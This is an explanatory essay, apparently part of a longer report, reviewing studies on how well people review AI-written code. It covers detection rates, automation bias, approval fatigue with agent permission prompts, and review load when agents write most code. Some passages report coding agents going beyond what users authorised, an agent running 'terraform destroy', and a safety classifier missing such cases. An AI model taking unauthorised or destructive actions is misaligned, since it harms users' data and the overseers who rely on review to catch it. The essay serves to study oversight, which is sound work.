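Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how many flaws people find in AI-written code. Recent research more often measures time, attention or opinion. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), for example, tracked developers' eye movements over human-written code falsely labeled as AI-written. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking.

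*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a pipeline reviewer's situation. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect the researchers had planted in the other two. Participants had the full written requirements, could run the code on their own examples, and knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

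Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another. It also rose with self-rated skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced participants.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the required automated checks, but much of this extra checking could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but didn't. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing cancelled charges could not. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

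Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
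| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could expose the defect. The other nine failures came after the participant had produced such evidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their confidence did not differ in the same way, and after most of their misses they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

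Halfway through the experiment, participants learned how their first three solutions had done, which is roughly equivalent to the warning in the 2021 study. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often after that, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of the improvement. A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people.

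The experiment doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to review, because the 39% lies within the range for human-written code and the experiment had no human-written code for comparison. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and the defects were planted. In some ways the participants had an easier job than someone reviewing a migration, because everything they needed was in the requirements and the code.

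Some teams hope to save effort by having people review an agent's tests rather than its code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) measured how well people review assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right.

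They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. In one example, a function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so it rejects a correct answer whenever that list contains a shared item more than once. A reader who thinks only of lists without repeats won't notice the error.

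The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Current models presumably write fewer bad assertions, but the remaining bad ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

### Does AI-written code have more hidden flaws?

The older detection rates would apply fairly well to AI-written code if agents made the same mistakes as people, but comparisons of human and AI code disagree on whether they do. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran scanners over more than 500,000 Python and Java samples from GitHub projects and three AI models. The AI code was shorter, simpler and more repetitive. It had fewer defective samples than the human code in Python but many more in Java. In both languages it had more vulnerabilities, including passwords and keys written directly into the code.

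By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people and finds no type of vulnerability that is significantly more common in the agents' work. Passwords and keys appeared in the code in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The results may differ because the newer agents are better or because people give agents different jobs from the ones they do themselves. The agents also worked inside whole projects, whereas Cotroneo and colleagues had models write isolated functions.

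Other figures have no human comparison, so they are inconclusive. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) scanned 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, by early 2024. The scanner identified no vulnerability in 87.9% of them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that 15.4% of 675 security-related pull requests from agents introduced at least one new scanner warning, and that maintainers merged many of the flawed ones.

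There is some evidence that AI-written code has different patterns of bugs from human code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier research that identified ten such patterns. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which examines bug fixes by agents, reports that bugs were rarer than untidy code but often severe, and that higher acceptance rates didn't consistently go with better code.

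None of these comparisons sorts flaws by how hard they are for a person to see. Most of them count scanner warnings, and a flaw like the one in the inactive-accounts script wouldn't trigger a warning. It is therefore still unknown whether agents produce more hidden flaws than people.

### Short scripts that depend on unseen data

Migration and deletion scripts are usually short, which should help reviewers, but even a short script can require a reviewer to know a lot about the data it changes. A reviewer can read the whole inactive-accounts script in a minute or two, and it touches one file, but its effect depends on a million rows that aren't in the pull request.

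The script's flaw has several of the features that made flaws hard to find in the experiments. It is partly an omission, because the script has no exception for customers who sign in through their employer. Like the missing limit on a number, it shows only when the reviewer imagines a particular input, here an active customer with an empty login date. A reviewer can think of trying a negative number without special knowledge, but won't think of this input without knowing how those customers sign in. The detection rate is probably closer to the 21% for the missing limit than to the 65% for SQL injection, though nobody has measured it for scripts like this.

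Suppose a quarter of the company's engineers know that some active customers never get a login date, and that those who know would think of it half the time while reading the script. A randomly chosen reviewer then has a 12.5% chance of catching the flaw. The team could add a question to the review form, such as "Which active accounts might have an empty login date?", but even if it reminded every reviewer who knew, the chance would rise only to 25%. To do better, the team has to send the script to someone who knows how customers sign in.

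Having an agent write the script also removes one of the people who might have known about the empty dates. If one engineer writes the script and another reviews it, and each independently has a 25% chance of knowing, the chance that at least one of them knows is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. If an agent writes the script from the project's files, and the files don't mention those customers, only the reviewer might know, so the chance is 25%. This difference would remain even if the agent wrote better code than the engineer in every other respect.

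The team can also have the dry run report how many of the selected accounts have no login date. If the count were 120,000 out of 160,000, a reviewer who had never heard of employer sign-in might still wonder why three-quarters of the accounts had apparently never been used. In the terms of Dissanayake and colleagues, the reviewer would have evidence that could expose the defect without having to think of the right test, and would only need to interpret it.

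### What else review is for

Teams review code partly to find bugs, but a reviewer also learns how the code works and may suggest a simpler design. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) recommends keeping people in AI-assisted review partly so that they continue to share knowledge. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply, and that human review of agent-written code provides no genuine assurance. The experiments support only the weaker claim that human reviewers miss many flaws. A check that catches 39% of silent defects, or even 21%, still provides some assurance.

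People may also contribute something different from AI reviewers. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that people did relatively better on bugs that make code hard to maintain and relatively worse on severe ones. But a bug counts as a human miss only if someone reported it after the merge, so minor bugs that nobody reported are left out. This would make people look better at minor bugs than they are. The paper also states that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, but that figure only reflects how the researchers chose the tasks and isn't a detection rate.

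The wider benefits of code review matter more the longer the code will last. A new table may stay in a database for years, so it is worth having several people understand it and argue about its design. No one will have to maintain a one-off deletion script after it has run.

Even so, commenting on a deletion's design can matter more than searching for its bugs. A reviewer who knows nothing about employer sign-in might still ask why the script deletes the accounts immediately instead of blocking them for a month first. If the agent changed the script to block them first, 120,000 active customers would be locked out and would complain, but the company could restore their access the same day.

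## Do reviewers trust AI-written code too much?

Even a reviewer who knows how customers sign in may approve the inactive-accounts script if every test has passed and the agent's description sounds right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong recommendation, as Grigorev did when he let the agent run `terraform destroy`. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a reviewer approves a bad script because every check passed.

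### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them and some without. The computer was usually right, but it missed six events and gave wrong advice on six others. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. Those with the computer also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

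Professionals make the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

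The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a working product, and a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one. The figures show how strongly wrong advice can influence an expert, but they don't predict how often this will happen in a hospital.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians could choose whether to use a language model's advice. One group got advice that contained errors, and the other got advice without them. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on what appears to be the same trial, puts the loss of accuracy from the flawed advice at 14 percentage points compared with unassisted physicians. If the comparison was instead with physicians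 who got correct advice, as the trial's abstract says, part of the 14 points may be the benefit of that advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below what they achieved with no advice. It also cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and that an explanation from the machine can increase their trust in a wrong answer. The last two findings are worrying for deletion scripts, because reviewers have to investigate live data to verify a script, and the agent usually supplies a fluent explanation in the pull request.

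### When errors become rare

People also miss more targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found anything gave up on each image sooner, often before they would have noticed the tool.

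When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may be more likely to miss each one. That makes the agent harder to supervise, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more accidents. At the rates in the experiment, reviewing 1,000 images would produce 35 misses if 500 contained tools, and 3 if 10 did. For the same number of changes, more errors would get past review only if the miss rate rose faster than the share of flawed changes fell. But because of the low-prevalence effect, a miss rate measured when errors were common is misleading once they become rare. A team that had measured a 7% miss rate would expect 0.7 misses among the 10 tools, about a quarter of the actual number.

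A person searching a picture for a tool knows what one looks like, but a code reviewer may never have heard of employer sign-in. Rarity should make reviewers less likely to think of a relevant fact (*a* in the earlier formula), but it has no obvious effect on whether they know it (*k*).

No code-review experiment appears to have varied only the share of flawed changes, so the size of the effect in code is unknown. Dissanayake and colleagues saw better results just after a visible failure, which is consistent with the effect, but those results come from few cases.

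### Do people skim code labelled as AI-written?

Some papers on code security treat it as settled that developers check AI-written code less carefully. For example, Surikov (2026) writes in *Securing AI-Generated Code* that a "documented bias" reduces developers' scrutiny of it, citing earlier work. The eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* tested whether labeling code as AI-written is enough to make reviewers check it less carefully.

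In the experiment, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out, and the researchers had added faults to it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced each one. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

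Participants looked at labelled code for longer. A label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they otherwise spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference on very short passages.

The researchers judged how thoroughly participants read the code by measuring how far their eyes jumped from one resting point to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

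These results count against the claim that people skim AI-written code. They don't show that people find more of its faults, because the researchers didn't score whether participants found the planted ones. Participants may have spent some of the extra time reading the prompt, which 14 of them said they used. Several looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. This habit is useful because the prompt is closer to the original request than the agent's description of its own work.

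Trust also affected what some people looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect untidy code rather than faulty logic, so they concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for mistakes in the logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend a long time on the inactive-accounts script and still miss its flaw, because the script is tidy.

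Reviewers may also trust the tests instead of the author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* cites an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues (2020), in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labeled machine-generated. This is reasonable if someone else wrote the tests, but much less so if the agent wrote them.

Other people distrust code labeled as AI-written. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities and asked them to choose the better one. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, although two AI models had written all of them. Participants could then change their choices.

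The analysis covered 79 master's students and 14 professionals. They abandoned their chosen patch in 17% of cases when they were told that an AI had written it, and in 6% when they were told that a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, which is too few cases to rule out a smaller bias. More than 70% of the participants' explanations didn't mention who had written the patch.

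This distrust alone would not make a pipeline safer. AI models wrote every patch, so students who switched to the "human" one were responding to a false label rather than to anything in the code. Participants also chose between two patches that had both passed their tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would reject a bad patch shown on its own.

The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students, and paid more attention to coding practices and readability. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. If so, they were relying on an earlier check rather than placing special trust in AI authors. A reviewer at the end of a pipeline might miss a plausible but wrong script for the same reason.

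### How an AI review steers a human reviewer

Many pipelines show the human reviewer an AI reviewer's comments along with the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the human review. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review written by GPT-4 in another third, and got a supposedly automatic review that correctly identified every planted issue in the rest.

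On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their reviews listed more issues than those of developers working alone (11.8 compared with 7.7), but the typical review in both groups found half of the planted issues. Two other developers rated severity on a scale up to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. The AI review therefore added mostly minor findings and didn't help developers find more of the serious problems.

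GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, the combined reviews would have found about 71% of the issues:

1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 0.71

The actual figure of about 50% means that developers found only around 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed, possibly because both found the same easy ones. If GPT-4 found only issues that the developers would have found anyway, the combined result would be 50% even if the developers' behaviour didn't change.

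But the AI reviews do seem to have changed where developers commented. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly where GPT-4 had already commented. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review drew attention away from the rest of the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same result as a sign that automated support can pull reviewers towards easier problems.

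This resembles an error of omission, because people searched less where the tool had flagged nothing. The high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of an error of commission, because many of the comments were valid. Developers who received the complete review were right to keep nearly all of it.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark results show that AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4, but the way their comments steer human reviewers could still matter. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 72% of the bugs, and a person who has read its comments finds 14% of the rest. Together they find 76%. If the person found half of the rest instead, the total would be 86%.

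Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. This would keep the human check independent, but it may not be popular. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar who tried two tools generally preferred the one that gave them an AI review at the start. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

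The AI review doesn't necessarily save time either. Even the developers who got a complete and correct review took about as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but the average pull request took longer to close.

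### Confidence among AI-assisted programmers

Older research looks at people who write code with an AI assistant and decide for themselves whether to accept its suggestions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those who had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those who didn't, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write more secure code.

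A similar experiment from the same period gave a milder result. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The two experiments used different tasks and languages, so both results can be right, but together they don't support a general rule that AI assistance makes code much less secure.

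Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their bug rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding on confidence may be less outdated. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) still lists overconfident acceptance among the main ways that vulnerable AI code reaches real projects, though it reviews earlier studies and adds no new experiment. The confidence that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after missed defects is consistent with this, but they had no comparison group working without an agent.

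### Why users approve nearly every request

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version also had a standing rule that allowed a general-purpose program such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any script it writes without asking.

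Users may approve requests this easily because they trust the agent too much, because they are tired of answering and have stopped reading, or because they have correctly judged that nearly all of them are harmless.

The approval rate for ordinary permission requests doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If 2 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but someone might reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that users are good at spotting danger.

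A better test is to plant a request that users should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Nothing dangerous would have run if they approved.

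Testers who read carefully and judged well would have refused the planted command, so correct judgement can't be the full explanation in this experiment. Fatigue seems to have played some part. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the early rate had lasted throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline explains roughly 36 of the 910 misses, and most testers would have approved the command even at the start.

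After 50 harmless requests, a tester is more tired and has more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect fatigue, growing trust or the low-prevalence effect, and the experiment didn't vary these separately.

The testers may also have been less careful than engineers working on their own systems, because they knew they were in a study and the code and data weren't theirs. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's commands so the user doesn't have to, and so had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. A 13.6% detection rate for a single command in a test environment is not a good estimate of how often a database administrator would catch a problem when reading a migration.

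The same experiment shows that a tired or inattentive approver might add little to an automated check. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its earlier post reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

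Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently, so counting only approvals could make them look careless. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble. This can work while an agent is editing files on a branch, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

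### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment on why reviewers approve requests easily would need to plant dangerous requests among harmless ones and change one condition at a time. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Predicted result | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | People approve a bad request more often when they think a capable AI made it | The same request, attributed to an AI or to a junior colleague |
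| Fatigue | People catch fewer bad requests as decisions pile up, and recover after a break | The same request at random points, with and without a break beforehand |
| Correct judgement | People approve almost everything harmless but refuse most bad requests | Refusal rates for harmless and dangerous requests |

To measure the low-prevalence effect as well, researchers could keep the number of requests each person reviews the same and vary how many are dangerous. If people caught a larger share of the dangerous requests when one in ten was dangerous than when one in a hundred was, fatigue would not explain the difference.

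Records of what reviewers do before they approve would also help. A reviewer who opens the dry run and queries the database before approving a bad script may lack a fact about how customers sign in, while one who approves it in four seconds may know that fact but not have thought of it. Time alone is a poor guide, though, because participants in the eye-tracking experiment spent longer on labelled code without reading it more closely.

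A company could run a small version of this experiment on its own pull requests. Someone outside the review team would add a few flawed scripts to the queue and block the pipeline from running them, even after approval. The company could then count how many its reviewers catch, and ask those who approved one what they had checked. The flawed scripts would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching an obvious error, such as a command that deletes an entire database, wouldn't show whether reviewers would question an empty login date.

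## What happens to human review when agents write most of the code?

In most of the experiments described so far, each person reviewed a few pieces of code and had no queue. When agents write most of a team's code, the review queue can grow faster than the team does. Even careful reviewers then have to choose which changes to read closely, and some changes may reach production without anyone reading them.

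### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the results using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

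By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work, and the average active developer opened 44 a month, up from 21. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, both before and after the increase. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

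These percentages apply to very different totals. The table shows what they would mean for a company that started with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but approvals without comments nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

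The doubled load per reviewer includes pull requests that skipped human review. Excluding those, and assuming the number of reviewers per change stayed the same, each reviewer handled about 60% more pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment than before.

Review with written comments also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests reviewed this way took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delivery times improved in early 2026 because more changes bypassed this kind of review, some through AI review and automatic approval.

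Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-authored changes in particular. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were just as likely to review the AI-authored ones, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer to finish. This suggests that reviewers gave changes less attention because of their workload, not because they especially trusted AI.

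### How an hour of attention divides

Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day to approve six changes, or 10 minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles, each gets 5 minutes. The changes may also get longer, as they did at the company, where the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who went from six changes of 35 lines to twelve of 61 would have 5 seconds per line instead of 17.

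In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect as on the tasks where they missed it. The extra time may not have caused the better results, but some useful checks take more than 5 minutes.

The reviewer could instead keep spending 10 minutes each on five of the twelve changes and split the last 10 minutes among the other seven, or about 86 seconds each. Suppose a careful 10-minute reading catches half of the flawed changes and an 86-second glance catches 5%. The table shows the results over 100 such hours if 2% of changes are flawed.

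| | Six changes an hour | Twelve changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 600 | 1,200 |
| Flawed changes | 12 | 24 |
| Caught | 6 | about 6 |
| Missed | 6 | about 18 |

When the number of changes doubles, the number of escaped errors triples, because the reviewer catches no more flaws than before. The share of flawed changes would have to fall from 2% to about 0.7% to bring escaped errors back to six.

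Both columns satisfy a rule that a person must approve every change. The pipeline can confirm that somebody clicked the approval button, but not that they read the code. A company's records can therefore show full compliance while the average change gets much less attention.

The company's figures resemble this uneven split, since the typical reviewer left about as many comments as before while silent approvals doubled. But a reviewer may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so the figures don't show how much reviewers read.

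Review can also take up more of engineers' time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to analyse blog posts and forum threads by software practitioners. Some practitioners describe engineers who skim the code they review, while others say they spend more of the week on review and find it more tiring than writing code.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. People learn how a system works partly by reading changes to it, so a team that skims changes now will understand less when it reviews later ones. This would slowly lower *k*, the chance in the earlier formula that a reviewer knows the fact that exposes a flaw. Agarwal and colleagues base this hypothesis on practitioners' opinions and haven't tested it.

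### Reverts, fixes and lost data

He and his colleagues looked for signs that thinner review was letting more bad code through and found no clear ones. One sign would be more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI.

The researchers also counted bug fixes that followed a merge. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers were more active in general, with no significant extra tendency to fix bugs. The result was similar after two weeks.

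This is evidence in the company's favour. If lighter human review had let through many broken features, developers would probably have had to undo or repair more of them. AI reviewers may have caught some of the bugs that people no longer looked for, and some of the lost human comments may have been about style.

The evidence on ordinary bugs isn't entirely reassuring, though. He and colleagues estimate that developers' AI use increased their bug-fix pull requests by a factor of 2.6 and their pull requests overall by a factor of 1.8. The data don't show whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

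Reverts and follow-up fixes are much weaker evidence about rare, severe errors. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes and reverts 200 of them, or 2%. If one more change deletes a customer database and the team reverts it, the rate rises to 2.01%, just as it would if the change had only made a button the wrong colour.

The team might not revert the inactive-accounts script at all, because reverting it would remove it from the code but wouldn't bring back the 120,000 active accounts. The team would restore a backup, as SAM did, which neither measure counts. The follow-up measure would also miss a repair that was made by a different person, was made in a different project, or began more than two weeks after the merge.

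He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, and they treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results therefore can't show whether the company lost data more often.

### What delivery surveys add

Surveys across many companies have linked AI adoption to less stable software delivery, which roughly means more releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 5,000 survey responses. DORA is Google's research programme on software delivery. In announcing the results, Google Cloud (2025) said that AI adoption was still associated with instability. Its explanation is that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses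 later in the process, so a higher volume of changes causes instability where tests are weak or feedback is slow.

DORA's latest annual report predates much of the growth at He and colleagues' company. It also relies on self-reports and shows only an association, so unstable companies may differ from stable ones in other ways. A company with good tests could adopt AI and remain stable, which would fit both DORA's explanation and the flat revert rate.

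DORA also published a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it found that organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews make their existing disorder worse when they adopt AI.

More recent figures from vendors disagree about the trend. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* adds 2026 data from 22,000 developers, in which the median time in review had risen by 441% and measures of quality and stability had worsened. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, saw an improvement. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate of test runs on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low by August 2026, though review was still slow. But a script like the inactive-accounts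 one would pass those tests.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 16% had recorded human involvement.

These figures combine very different projects, so they may not mean that people neglect agents' work. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the projects where their data included both. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in those projects.

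| | Agent's pull requests | Person's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any human involvement | 30% | 31% |
| Review by humans alone | 6% | 17% |

Within the same projects, agents' changes were slightly more likely than human-written ones to get a review, and people took part about equally often for both. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues had no human-written changes from those projects for comparison, so reviews may be rare there whoever writes the code.

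In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who only gave such an instruction still counts towards the 30%, even though they may not have evaluated the code.

Silent approvals also make human review hard to measure. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they can't tell whether anyone read it, and they warn against treating the resulting count as proof of lost oversight. Under the same rule, 61% of pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study would have had no human review even before the surge.

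Agarwal and colleagues found a trend on GitHub opposite to the company's. Among agents' merged pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. But in 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who started the agent. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

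With the inactive-accounts script, this developer might know no more than the agent about the empty login dates.

Changes that open-source maintainers reject also take up their attention. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-value AI output. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. The pull requests were submitted to only 76 projects, two of which received 42% of the total, so the burden is heavy in some projects and absent or unlabelled in most.

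### Should people still read all the code?

Some teams have stopped having people review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that forbids people to write or review code. People supply specifications and test scenarios, and agents revise the code until it passes. For any task a person is doing, McCarthy's guiding question is why the model isn't doing it instead. The evidence on human review gives this position some support, because reviewers miss many flaws and often approve code without comment.

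Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration, asks in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* how banning human review could be sensible when language models make "inhuman mistakes". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the method inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers and concluded that people still need to take part in review, since even the best model missed some bugs that human reviewers had caught.

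StrongDM's method is better suited to code that an agent can keep correcting than to deletions, where a missing scenario may go unnoticed until the data is gone.

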